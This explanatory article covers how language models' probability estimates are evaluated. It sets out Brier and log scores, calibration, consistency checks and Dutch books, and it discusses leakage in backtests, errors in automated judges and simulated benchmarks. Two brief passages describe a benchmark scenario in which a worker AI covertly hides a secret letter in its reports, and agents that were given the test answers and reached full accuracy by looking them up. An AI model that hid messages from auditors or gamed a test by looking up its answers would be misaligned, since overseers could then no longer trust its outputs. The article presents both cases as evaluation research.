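# Judging a model's probability estimates by their consistency with one another or by the truth

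## What are the two ways of judging a probability estimate?

A probability estimate is a number between 0 and 1 that a forecaster gives for the chance that a statement is true. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, now produce such estimates on subjects from elections to share prices. An evaluator can compare an estimate with the truth, or compare it with the same model's other estimates to check whether they are consistent under the laws of probability.

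Suppose a model gives 0.6 to "it will rain tomorrow" and, in a separate conversation, 0.6 to "it will not rain tomorrow". Exactly one of these statements will turn out true, so their probabilities should add up to 1. They add up to 1.2, so we can tell that the estimates are inconsistent before we know whether it rains. To judge which estimate is further from the truth, we need to know the outcome. If it rains, the estimate for rain was off by 0.4 and the estimate for no rain by 0.6. If it stays dry, the errors are reversed.

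### Getting a number out of a model

An evaluator can't read a language model's degree of belief directly, and has to obtain a number through a procedure called elicitation. Several methods are in use, and the simplest is to ask the model. In *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2024) asked models either for a percentage or for a phrase such as "almost certain", which they converted into a number.

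Another procedure uses token probabilities. A model writes in small units of text called tokens, and before writing each one it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The evaluator can show the model a claim, ask whether it is true, and take the probability of the token "True" as the estimate. A cruder method is to average the log probabilities of all the tokens in an answer and convert the average back into a probability. The result partly depends on how common the wording is, so a correct answer in unusual words can score low. Some companies also do not release these probabilities. Lyu and colleagues, for example, could not get them for GPT-3.5-turbo or GPT-4.

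The remaining procedure is to ask the model the same question many times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and count the answers. If 24 of 40 answers to "will it rain tomorrow?" are yes, the estimate is 0.6. The share of matching answers is the model's sampling agreement.

The three procedures can give different numbers for the same model and question, so a score always describes a model together with a way of asking it. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested fifteen models on stock-return forecasts. Their basic set-up put each question in a separate session, because questions from different users arrive that way. They also caution that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may or may not match "true" beliefs in any meaningful sense. Accuracy is likewise a property of the responses, which may or may not reflect such beliefs.

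### Scoring estimates against the truth

Judging an estimate by the truth requires ground truth, also called a label, which is an external record of what happened or, in some cases, the exact probability. The exact probability of heads for a fair coin is 0.5, so an estimate of 0.9 is off by 0.4. The exact probability of rain tomorrow is unknown, so the evaluator has to score a fractional estimate against a yes-or-no outcome.

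The Brier score of a forecast is the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, (p − y)², where p is the estimate and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score for a set of forecasts is the average of their individual scores. Lower is better, and zero is perfect. The log score is −log of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is also better for the log score, but it has no upper limit. A forecaster who gives probability 0 to something that then happens scores infinity.

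Suppose three invented forecasters each estimate the chance of rain on five days, three of which turn out rainy. Ana varies her estimate from day to day, Ben gives 0.6 every time, and Cleo is almost certain every time.

| Day | Weather | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rain | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| 2 | rain | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| 3 | dry | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| 4 | rain | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.01 |
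| 5 | dry | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| Brier score | | 0.156 | 0.240 | 0.196 |
| Log score (natural logarithm) | | 0.453 | 0.673 | 0.929 |

Ana's squared errors are 0.01, 0.04, 0.36, 0.36 and 0.01, which sum to 0.78, so her Brier score, the average over the five days, is 0.156. She does best on both scores. Ben and Cleo swap ranks between the two scores because Cleo was nearly right on four days but badly wrong on day 4. Her log score for that day alone is 4.6, whereas the squared error for a single day can't exceed 1.

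More generally, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) point out in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that different scores of this kind can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so an evaluator has to choose the score with the application in mind. Even when comparing estimates with the truth, the evaluator must decide how much worse a confident error is than a timid one.

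Both scores are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best score on average by reporting what it really believes. In Waghmare and Ziegel's notation, S(P, Q) is the average penalty for reporting P when the outcome follows Q, and the rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q. It is strictly proper if only the honest report reaches the minimum. (Some authors turn the sign round, so that higher is better; Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, do.)

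For the Brier score a line of algebra shows it. A forecaster who believes in rain with probability q and reports p expects the penalty

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on the report, and the squared term is zero only when p = q, so an honest report minimizes the average penalty. This is not true if the penalty is the absolute difference between p and y. With a belief of 0.6, an honest report then has an average penalty of 0.48 and a report of 1 has an average penalty of only 0.40, so the forecaster does best by reporting certainty.

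Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed his score with this problem in mind. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he complained that existing systems tempted forecasters to hedge by forecasting something other than what they expected. His original version adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 instead of the 0 to 1 used here.

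### Why calibration is not enough

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 70% of the claims to which it gives a probability of 0.7 are true. Calibration is useful because it lets users take the model's estimates at face value. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. To compute it, the evaluator sorts the estimates into buckets by value, finds the gap in each bucket between the average estimate and the share of claims that are true, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of estimates in its bucket.

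Ben forecast 0.6 every day and it rained on three days out of five, so he is perfectly calibrated, with a calibration error of 0. Ana's error is 0.32 with five equal buckets, 0.16 with two and 0.04 with one. Five forecasts are far too few for a serious measurement, but this sensitivity to the choice of buckets is a known defect in larger samples too, which is why Lyu and colleagues relied mainly on the Brier score.

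Ben gives only the base rate, the overall frequency of rain, so his forecasts are nevertheless useless to anyone deciding whether to take an umbrella on Thursday. Brier worked through the same case with real forecasts. On ten occasions, three of them rainy, the actual forecasts scored 0.19 on his scale, where lower is better, while a constant forecast of 0.3 would have scored 0.42. He concluded that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies is not enough to show how useful the forecasts are, and that one must also know how often the forecaster gives probabilities close to 0 or 1. The Brier score reflects both, so Ana scores better than Ben despite her worse calibration.

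Ben does get some credit for knowing the base rate, though. A forecaster who said "no rain" on all ten of Brier's occasions would have scored 0.6, worse than a constant forecast of 0.3. A forecaster with no skill beyond knowing the base rate does best to state it.

### Checking estimates against one another

Unlike evaluation against the truth, reference-free evaluation needs no labels, because it compares a model's estimates only with one another. It checks whether the estimates are coherent, meaning that at least one probability distribution fits all of them. For tomorrow's weather, a distribution assigns some probability r to rain and 1 − r to no rain. Estimates of 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain are incoherent, because no value of r fits both. Estimates of 0.6 for rain and 0.4 for no rain are coherent, and so are 0.01 and 0.99, even when dark clouds make rain likely.

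Evaluators often test one rule at a time, and each such test is called a consistency check. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses ten. The negation check, which is the one in the rain example, requires the estimates for P and not-P to sum to 1. The consequence check requires that if P implies Q, the estimate for P is no higher than the estimate for Q, so "more than 10 mm of rain tomorrow" can't get a higher estimate than "rain tomorrow". Another check requires the estimate for P multiplied by the estimate for Q given P to equal the estimate for both P and Q. These rules hold whatever happens, so an evaluator can apply them today to a question about 2028.

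An evaluator can measure incoherence by treating each of the model's estimates as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement comes true. Someone who sells the model tickets for both rain and no rain collects $1.20 and pays out exactly $1. A set of bets at the model's own prices that wins whatever happens is called a Dutch book. The arbitrage profit is the largest gain that such a set can guarantee once the evaluator has fixed the size of the bets, and it measures how incoherent the estimates are.

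The sure gain of 20 cents proves that the two estimates cannot both be right. It doesn't show how to correct them, since 0.6 and 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, and 0.5 and 0.5 would all be consistent. A model whose estimates are consistent may also still be badly wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%, and whose estimates are perfectly coherent on any set of questions.

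### Three meanings of "self-consistency"

Papers on language models use "consistency" to mean several different things, as Lyu and colleagues remark. Three of these meanings are easy to confuse here.

Sampling agreement measures how often a model gives the same answer when asked one question repeatedly in the same wording. Evaluators usually use it to produce a confidence estimate, but they still have to check that estimate against the truth. Lyu and colleagues drew 40 answers to each problem in nine sets of reasoning tasks, took the share that matched the most common answer as the model's confidence in it, and computed the Brier score against the correct answers. For Codex, an OpenAI model long since superseded, sampling agreement gave the best estimates on those tasks, with an average Brier score of 0.151 (lower is better), compared with 0.209 for the answer's token probabilities and 0.249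 for stated percentages. But a model that makes the same mistake all 40 times gets a confidence of 1, and evaluators can detect the mistake only by comparing its answer with the correct one.

Stability under rewording means that a model gives the same estimate however a question is worded. If it gives 0.6 for "will it rain tomorrow?" and 0.5 for "will tomorrow be a wet day?", the difference is rewording noise. The difference also breaks a law of probability, since two descriptions of one event must have the same probability, and Paleka and colleagues include paraphrase among their ten checks. It is still useful to treat rewording noise separately, because an evaluator can remove most of it by averaging over many wordings. Incoherence that remains after averaging is persistent incoherence, and points to something other than sensitivity to phrasing.

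Coherence in the full sense concerns different questions that are logically connected. It is a standard for evaluating estimates and does not produce a confidence figure. The model in the rain example could pass both of the other tests perfectly and still be incoherent. It might give 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain on every repetition and in every wording, and its estimates would still add up to 1.2. A report that a model is "self-consistent" therefore means little unless readers know which of the three properties was measured.

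### Where the distinction comes from

This sense of "coherent" goes back to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. In 1937 he called degrees of belief incoherent if they are open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss, and coherent otherwise. By his theorem, being coherent amounts to obeying the probability axioms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, the British philosopher Frank Ramsey had already mentioned in passing that someone whose degrees of belief break the axioms could have a book made against him.

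The distinction between consistency and accuracy comes from the psychology of judgment. In a 1996 book, the psychologist Kenneth Hammond argued that researchers had been grading human judgment by two different standards, often without noticing. He called them correspondence, which is how well a judgment fits the facts, and coherence, which is how well it fits logic or a formal model. Hammond noted that coherence applies even where "no test of empirical accuracy may be available in principle or fact" (reprinted in Dunwoody, 2009, *Introduction to the special issue*).

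Whether a judgment counts as good can depend on which standard is used. Dunwoody (2009), in *Theories of truth as assessment criteria in judgment and decision making*, uses the example of base-rate neglect. In word problems like those Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made famous in 1973, people estimating a stranger's profession relied on a personality sketch and largely ignored how common each profession was. They did badly by the standard of Bayes's theorem, the rule for combining a base rate with new evidence. Dunwoody and two colleagues later had people predict events in a simulated environment, with a point for every correct prediction. Participants looked fairly sensible by that standard, since they chose the answer the base rate favoured 69% of the time when relying on it worked 10% better, and 26% of the time when it worked 10% worse.

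Hammond uses "coherence" more broadly than evaluators of language models do. For Hammond, it covers agreement with an outside norm, such as the Bayesian answer to a word problem, as well as agreement among a person's own judgments. Dunwoody proposes separating the two and calls the second intrapersonal coherence. The rain example is a failure of intrapersonal coherence, because the only evidence against the model's answer is another answer it gave.

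## When do labels fail as a yardstick?

Evaluators with plenty of reliable labels have little reason not to use them. Consistency checks become attractive when labels arrive late, depend heavily on luck, contain errors or have no clear meaning. Evaluators who prefer ground truth have an answer to each of these problems, but some work better than others.

### Questions that take years to resolve

Planners often want forecasts of events several years away. The outcomes come too late to help anyone decide whether to trust the model, because its developer will probably have replaced it by then.

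Paleka and colleagues, whose ten consistency checks were described earlier, built a benchmark for such questions. They had a language model write questions dated 1 October 2024 about events up to 2028, such as whether Switzerland would hold a referendum on joining the European Union. From 900 questions that passed an automatic screening, they generated 300 groups of logically related questions for each of the ten checks, or 3,000 groups. An evaluator can test a model on these and get a result the same day.

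The benchmark was tried on one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. A check counted as failed if the inconsistency was at least as serious as giving 0.5 to a statement and 0.6 to its negation. GPT-4o failed 49% of the negation checks, 37% of the paraphrase checks and 7% of the consequence checks. It failed 66% of the checks that compare the estimate for "P and Q" with the product of the estimates for P and for Q given P.

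Paleka and colleagues call the benchmark a working prototype. All its questions are public, so a developer could train a model to pass, and they suggest that a later version keep some questions secret. Accidental exposure during training does less harm than on an ordinary benchmark because there are no recorded answers to memorize. The larger uncertainty is whether a coherent model's forecasts will also prove accurate in 2028. Paleka and colleagues could compare coherence with accuracy only on questions that resolved within months, and they hypothesize that their findings extend to longer periods.

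### Testing on past events

Evaluators can get labels more quickly by testing the model on past events. In a backtest, the evaluator picks a date after the model's training data end, asks about events between then and now, and scores the answers immediately. The score is valid only if the model has no access to the outcomes. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that this is hard to guarantee.

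The choice of questions can reveal the answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100, and an evaluator reused the question in 2025 because its answer was already known. Nobody could have confirmed a "yes" before her hundredth birthday in 2026, so a model that knows the date of the test can deduce that the answer is no. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published benchmark needed no forecasting for this reason, and at least 10% in another. Questions that researchers write from news reports after the event can also reveal their answers, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. On one such set, even weak classifiers got more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions right.

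Answers also leak through search. Forecasting systems usually look up news, and in a backtest the evaluator restricts the search to pages from before the chosen date. But website owners update pages without changing the date, and search engines rank old pages using present-day knowledge. When Paleka, Goel and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a cutoff of December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only during the pandemic.

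Finally, a model's training data may include events after its official cutoff date. GPT-4o's cutoff was October 2023, and the model denied knowing of any meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly dated the meeting to 15 November. They could not rule out a good guess, since newspapers had already discussed in October a possible visit the following month.

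Most of these leaks have a remedy. Evaluators can keep only questions that they could have settled either way by the test date. They can also search a frozen archive instead of the live web, and treat the model's release date as its cutoff. These remedies leave fewer questions, poorer search results and a shorter period to test on. Paleka, Goel and colleagues also concede that they have no proof that leakage inflated any published result. Their gold standard is still a live test on open questions, which requires waiting for the answers. Testing on next month's events shortens the wait, but it only measures skill at forecasting a month ahead. Some kinds of event also have no recent examples to test on, as was true of pandemics before 2020.

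Consistency checks on open questions avoid the problem entirely, since there is no answer to leak.

### How much luck there is in an outcome

Even a correct label says little about a single estimate. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7, and that one forecaster gives it 0.7 and another 0.6. Their expected Brier scores are 0.21 and 0.22, a gap of only 0.01. If the event happens, the better forecaster's score is lower by 0.07 (0.09 against 0.16). If it doesn't, the better forecaster's score is higher by 0.13 (0.49 against 0.36). The difference between the two scores therefore swings by 0.2 depending on the outcome, and its standard deviation per question is

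0.2 × √(0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.09.

Over n independent questions of this kind, the standard error of the average difference is the standard deviation for a single question divided by √n. The gap of 0.01 equals two standard errors when n is about 340. The general formula is n = 16q(1 − q)/d², where q is the true probability and d is the second forecaster's error. If the error is halved to 0.05, about 1,340 questions are needed.

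With 340 questions, the measured gap has only about a 50% chance of reaching two standard errors. The evaluator needs about 680 questions to raise that chance to 80%. On a test of ten questions, the worse forecaster gets the better score about 35% of the time.

Forecasting questions are also rarely independent. Paleka, Goel and colleagues give the example of a model asked in September 2024 to forecast American politics in 2025. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election in between. An honest forecaster averages over both results. If a forecaster instead assumes that one candidate will win, it has a roughly even chance of an excellent score, so when many models with different biases compete, the top scorer may well have guessed and been lucky. A human forecaster who won a 2022 contest said that he had structured his answers to maximize his chance of winning. Testing over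 several separate periods, each with its own starting date, makes such gambles less likely to succeed.

Luck averages out over many independent questions, so with enough of them the Brier score will identify the better forecaster. A negation check cannot do this, because it only tests whether the probabilities of an event and its negation sum to 1. If one forecaster gives 0.7 and 0.3 and the other gives 0.6 and 0.4, both are coherent, and more such pairs would not separate them. Ignoring the outcomes keeps luck out of the check, but it also discards the information they carry about accuracy. The check's advantage is that a single pair can prove a fault, as in the rain example.

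### When the label is wrong

Some labels are wrong. Paleka and colleagues used a language model with search to record the outcomes of their short-range questions, and measured an error rate of under 5%. About half of the discrepancies came from contradictory reports online. Small error rates matter most for confident forecasts. If 3% of labels are flipped at random, events with a true probability of 0.99 will be labeled as having happened only about 96% of the time, and a forecaster will get the best average score by reporting 0.96 instead of 0.99. Under the log score, one wrong label can also give a confident forecaster a huge penalty, which is why Paleka and colleagues chose the Brier score.

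The problem is larger when models answer questions in free text. Researchers then want to know which uncertainty method, such as token probabilities or stated percentages, best separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones. They usually measure this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Computing AUROC requires labeling each answer as correct or incorrect, and a program usually does the labeling. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers and found that 61 of them (91%) used automated judges. Only 14 of those 61 compared the judge with human decisions.

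Some judges count the words that an answer shares with a reference answer and accept it if the overlap passes a threshold. Others are language models that read both answers. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, showed that the choice of judge can greatly change how uncertainty methods rank. They counted how often each of 14 methods ranked in the top three across question-answering tests. A method based on the least likely token in the answer did so 12.5% of the time when they averaged over several language-model judges, and 50% of the time when they picked the judge that favoured it most. For the length of the answer, used as a crude sign of uncertainty, the share rose from 31% to 56%.

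Purely random labelling errors would shrink the gap between two methods' scores but not change their order. Ielanskyi and colleagues show that if a judge flips each label with probability p, an AUROC of A becomes A(1 − 2p) + p in large samples. With 10% of labels flipped, scores of 0.8 and 0.7 shrink to 0.74 and 0.66. The order can change when the judge's errors are related to the confidence scores. For example, a judge that tends to reject long answers favours any method that gives long answers low confidence.

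Ilia and Aziz used human labels to measure how much automated judges distort the ranking of uncertainty methods. They collected four small language models' answers to 300 questions, had people mark the answers, and ranked seven uncertainty methods by AUROC. They then repeated the ranking with automated judges, grouped by how well each judge agreed with the human marks. Some of the results are below, where rank 1 is best and the ranks for judges are averages.

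| Model and questions | Uncertainty method | Human labels | Good judges | Medium judges | Bad judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, TriviaQA | stated confidence | 1 | 2.3 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Qwen 7B, TriviaQA | agreement with other sampled answers | 1 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| Qwen 7B, TriviaQA | entropy (spread of possible answers) | 7 | 6.0 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3B, unambiguous AmbigQA | length-adjusted answer probability | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

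For Qwen 7B, bad judges nearly reversed the ranking, moving the worst method close to the top. The last row shows that this doesn't always happen. Good judges kept the best methods near the top, but still lowered the AUROC of stated confidence on Llama 8B from 0.92 to about 0.81. A judge's group can depend on its threshold. One word-overlap measure was a good judge for Llama 8B on TriviaQA with a threshold of 0.1 and a medium one with 0.3. The study is small and covers only short answers, with 100 for each model and question set, mostly marked by one person.

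Some good remedies keep the labels. Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend using tasks that a program can check exactly, such as code with unit tests, and averaging over several judges for other tasks. With a single judge, the standard deviation of a method's AUROC reached 0.04, about as large as many differences between methods, and averaging over four roughly halved it. Ilia and Aziz found that a modest number of human labels was enough to tell good judges from bad ones in their settings.

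Checking consistency without labels still requires a judge. Paleka and colleagues used a language model to write their related questions and to check that one was the negation of another. If the model gets that check wrong, a sound pair of estimates can look incoherent.

### Questions without a single right answer

On some questions, competent people disagree and no record will settle who is right. Suppose 60 of the 100 people who read a remark call it rude. A model that gives a 0.6 probability of "rude" matches the readers exactly. But an evaluator who needs one label per remark takes the majority's answer, so every remark with this split is labelled "rude". Over many such remarks, the model that gives 0.6 has a calibration error of 0.4 against these labels, and a model that always gives 1 has an error of 0.

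People also disagree about whether an answer is correct. Ilia and Aziz had two people mark the same answers from Llama 8B and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.88 on trivia questions and 0.75 on ambiguous ones.

One solution is to ask many people and score the model against the distribution of their answers, so that 0.6 becomes the right estimate for the rude remark. Researchers have built data sets of repeated human judgments for this purpose, including ChaosNLI for inferences between sentences and CIFAR-10H for the contents of images. But Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProbabilityBench* that the resulting probabilities are estimates from a limited number of people and can depend on how the researchers collected the answers. With ten annotators, a share of 0.6 has a standard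 error of about 0.15, which is too large to distinguish an estimate of 0.6 from one of 0.7. With 100 annotators, the standard error is still about 0.05.

Scoring against human answers also turns the estimate into a forecast of what people will say. That may be all there is to know about whether something is rude, but if 60% of people believe a false claim about medicine, a model should not give that claim a probability of 0.6.

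An evaluator can check consistency before deciding what "rude" means. The estimates for "rude" and "not rude" should add up to 1, provided the word means the same thing in both questions. But passing this check does not show that an estimate of 0.6 measures anything in particular, such as the share of readers who would be offended or the model's uncertainty about a standard of politeness.

### What calibration misses

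Even plentiful, correct labels can fail to expose a fault if the evaluator checks only calibration. Ben, the invented forecaster who gave rain a probability of 0.6 every day, was perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts helped no one. A consistency check would not have exposed the fault either, as long as he also gave a probability of 0.4 to no rain.

Well-calibrated estimates can also be incoherent. *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, by Matta, Naphade and Zou, introduced CoherenceBench, a set of tests of whether a model's confidence estimates behave like probabilities. Widely used methods of estimating confidence looked well calibrated but systematically broke the rules of probability. Models gave lower confidence to the logically easier question 31% of the time. The simplest such error would be a failed consequence check, such as a lower estimate for "rain this week" than for "rain tomorrow".

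Common fixes that reduced calibration error left these violations of coherence unchanged. Recalibration, for example, often passes every estimate through the same rising curve, which might turn each 0.9 into 0.8 and each 0.8 into 0.65. If the estimate for "rain this week" was below the one for "rain tomorrow", it still is afterwards. Writing out reasoning before answering and training on human preferences made the estimates more useful but not coherent. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou conclude that current confidence estimates cannot be read as coherent probabilities. They also propose training models directly against Dutch books.

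In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) looked at changes of wording instead of logical relations. They argue that a model's confidence should stay the same when the prompt is reworded (robustness to the prompt) or the answer is reworded (stability), and should change when the answer's meaning changes (sensitivity). All three properties can be tested without knowing the correct answer.

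A simulation shows why sensitivity was added as a measure. Each of 100,000 imaginary questions had a difficulty and ten answers, which were more often wrong on harder questions. One confidence estimator used only the question's difficulty, so right and wrong answers to the same question got the same confidence. Its calibration error of 0.01, AUROC of 0.83 and Brier score of 0.17 were all respectable, but its sensitivity was 0.

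They then tested ten real methods on eleven language models and four sets of factual questions. Most methods were robust and stable but hardly sensitive. A classifier that reads the model's internal state at the end of the question, before the model answers, had a calibration error of 0.06 on science questions and a sensitivity of 0.00. On the question sets SciQ and PopQA, the highest sensitivity of any method was 0.25 out of a maximum of 1.

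A poor method can still have high sensitivity. The formula measures how far the confidence moves but not in which direction, so a method that gives wrong answers higher confidence than right ones could score well. In the simulation, an estimator that picked 0 or 1 at random had a sensitivity of 0.18. Xia and colleagues' measures are better for detecting estimators that ignore the answer than for ranking the rest. The researchers also used GPT-4o to decide which answers had the same meaning, and tested only English questions.

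### Tasks with exact probabilities

Evaluators can avoid most of these difficulties by asking questions about a simulated world. For ProbabilityBench, Dai and colleagues wrote three simulations, covering peer review, company defaults and an AI system suspected of leaking a secret. Each simulation draws hidden facts with known probabilities and determines the outcome from them by a fixed rule. The model reads a memo that reveals only some of the facts. The program calculates the exact probability of the outcome given the memo by adding up the probabilities of all the hidden states that would produce that memo, then finding the share of that total that comes from states in which the outcome occurs.

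The leak simulation is simple enough to work through. A worker AI gives each report a random 16-letter identifier. Half the time it also hides a secret letter at a position that depends on the type of report, replacing whatever was there. In one memo, the auditor knows that the secret is one of the eight letters from a to h, and the letter at the relevant position is h. If the worker hid the secret, a letter in that range was certain to appear. If it did not, the chance was 8/26. The probability that the worker hid the secret is therefore

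1 / (1 + 8/26) = 26/34 ≈ 0.765.

The memo does not explain the rule, so models have to infer it from example memos with their outcomes.

Dai and colleagues score an estimate q against the exact probability p with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)). The divergence is zero only if q equals p. When p is 0.7, an estimate of 0.7 scores 0 and an estimate of 0.6 scores about 0.02. An evaluator can therefore see on a single question the difference that took 340 outcomes to detect, but still needs many questions to judge a model's general ability.

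Comparing predictions with exact probabilities also reveals when a model has learned the labels. Dai and colleagues let some AI agents see the test answers. The agents could reach 100% accuracy by looking them up, but their predictions did worse on average against the exact probabilities than the best possible predictions from the memos. Researchers can also use exact probabilities to test evaluation methods. When Dai and colleagues used ordinary yes-or-no labels to measure the calibration of the exact probabilities within subgroups, they got an error above zero at every sample size, although the true error was zero.

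Among sixteen models that saw 25 examples each, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the exact probabilities in the peer review simulation, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did in the other two. More examples did not always help. In a separate comparison on peer review, GPT-5.6 Luna's average divergence rose from 0.199 without examples to 0.411 with 50.

These results come from simulations that differ from real forecasting. The memos follow fixed templates, and the probabilities are exact only because the researchers chose the rules. In the peer-review simulation, a paper without a serious flaw is accepted if a weighted score plus a random adjustment reaches 11.5. A model with an excellent understanding of real peer review would not necessarily reproduce that rule, and learning the rule from examples does not show that a model could forecast a real committee's decisions. No one can specify the hidden states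 behind a Swiss referendum in the same way. Dai and colleagues present the benchmark as a complement to tests on real data and as a place to try out evaluation methods before using them where the truth is unavailable.

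## How can incoherence be measured without labels?

An evaluator can check whether a model's estimate of the probability that Switzerland will hold a referendum by 2028 is consistent with its estimates for related events, even though no one can look up the true probability. The evaluator chooses events with known logical relations, asks the model about each one in a separate session, and computes a score for how badly the answers violate those relations. Researchers have proposed several such scores, which can rank the same faults differently.

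### Choosing the events and asking about them

Andrews and Sarkar derived all their events from a single number. They divided a stock's daily return by its standard deviation over the previous 60 trading days and sorted the result into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1. Any combination of ranges is an event, such as "below −1 or at least 1". Excluding the empty combination and the combination of all four ranges leaves 2⁴ − 2 = 14 events for each day, and the relations between them follow from their definitions.

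Paleka and colleagues had a language model combine ordinary forecasting questions. Random pairs often make odd questions, such as what SpaceX will be worth if Sri Lanka's rice production grows, so the researchers had a model rate 2,000 possible combinations for relevance and kept the best 200 for each check. One group of questions asks whether the space industry's annual revenue will exceed $1 trillion by the end of 2027 and whether the Democrats will win the House of Representatives in the 2026 midterms. It then repeats the revenue question twice, once assuming that the Democrats win and once assuming that they don't. Such questions are closer to what users ask than questions about ranges of stock returns.

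Asking each question in a separate session matters because a model that sees "rain" and "no rain" together can subtract its first answer from 1. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions into one prompt for GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights, the model's incoherence almost disappeared. The rest of the prompt should stay the same across sessions, because a model that learns something new between two questions can change its estimate without being incoherent. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) also suggests keeping the model in one role, such as a weather forecaster, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree.

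### Ten rules for related estimates

The simplest scores test one rule at a time. The table lists the ten rules that Paleka and colleagues use, where f(P) is the model's probability estimate for P. The examples all use the same invented forecaster, whose estimates are coherent. This forecaster gives a probability of 0.4 to rain tomorrow (P), 0.5 to wind (Q) and 0.3 to both.

| Check | Rule | Example |
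|---|---|---|
| Negation | f(P) + f(not P) = 1 | No rain gets 0.6. |
| Paraphrase | f(P) = f(Q) if P and Q mean the same | "A wet day" gets 0.4, like "rain". |
| Consequence | f(P) ≤ f(Q) if P implies Q | Heavy rain gets at most 0.4. |
| And-or | f(P) + f(Q) = f(P or Q) + f(P and Q) | "Rain or wind" gets 0.4 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.6. |
| And | f(P and Q) is at least f(P) + f(Q) − 1 and at least 0, and at most the smaller of f(P) and f(Q) | "Rain and wind" gets between 0 and 0.4. |
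| Or | f(P or Q) is at least the larger of f(P) and f(Q), and at most f(P) + f(Q) and at most 1 | "Rain or wind" gets between 0.5 and 0.9. |
| But | f(P or Q) = f(P) + f(Q but not P) | "Wind without rain" gets 0.2, since 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. |
| Conditional | f(P) × f(Q given P) = f(P and Q) | Wind, if it rains, gets 0.75, since 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3. |
| Chained conditional | f(P) × f(Q given P) × f(R given P and Q) = f(P, Q and R) | If floods get 0.1 given rain and wind, all three together get 0.03. |
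| Expected evidence | f(P) = f(P given Q) × f(Q) + f(P given not Q) × (1 − f(Q)) | Rain gets 0.6 if it is windy and 0.2 if it is calm, and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.4. |

Seven of the rules are equations. The other three (consequence, and, or) are inequalities, which are easier to satisfy by chance. For example, if a forecaster gives 0.4 to rain and 0.5 to wind, any probability from 0 to 0.4 for rain and wind together passes the "and" check. A low failure rate on an inequality is therefore weaker evidence of coherence than the same rate on an equation.

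### De Finetti's theorem

Testing rules one at a time can miss an inconsistency. Suppose a weather service classifies every day as wet, snowy or dry, and a model gives 0.4 to each class. The estimates add up to 1.2, but none of the ten rules applies to these three questions alone. Asking about "wet or snowy" as well would reveal the inconsistency. An answer of 0.8 would fail the negation check against "dry", and an answer of 0.6 would fail the "but" check.

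De Finetti's theorem supplies a criterion for the whole set. For any finite list of events with stated probabilities, two conditions are equivalent:

- No Dutch book exists, meaning that no set of bets at the stated probabilities wins whatever happens.
- At least one probability distribution gives every event on the list its stated probability.

The second condition implies the first. If a distribution fits all the estimates, every bet at those prices, and therefore every combination of bets, has an average profit of zero under that distribution. A combination with an average profit of zero can't make money in every outcome.

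The converse has a geometric explanation, which Hess and Levine (2024) work out in detail in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*. They treat a set of estimates as a point in space. The events "warm", "rainy" and "warm and rainy" have four possible outcomes, each a point with a 1 for every event that happens and a 0 for every event that doesn't: (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0). A probability distribution is a weighted average of outcomes, so the coherent estimates fill the tetrahedron with these four corners.

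Each face of the tetrahedron corresponds to one inequality, and the four together are exactly the "and" rule in the table, which is all there is to check for these three events. An incoherent set of estimates lies beyond at least one face, and an arbitrageur can work out what to bet from the equation of that face. If the model gives 0.3 to "warm" and 0.5 to "warm and rainy", the arbitrageur buys a $1 ticket on "warm" and sells one on "warm and rainy". This brings in 20 cents, and the ticket on "warm" pays out whenever the other one does.

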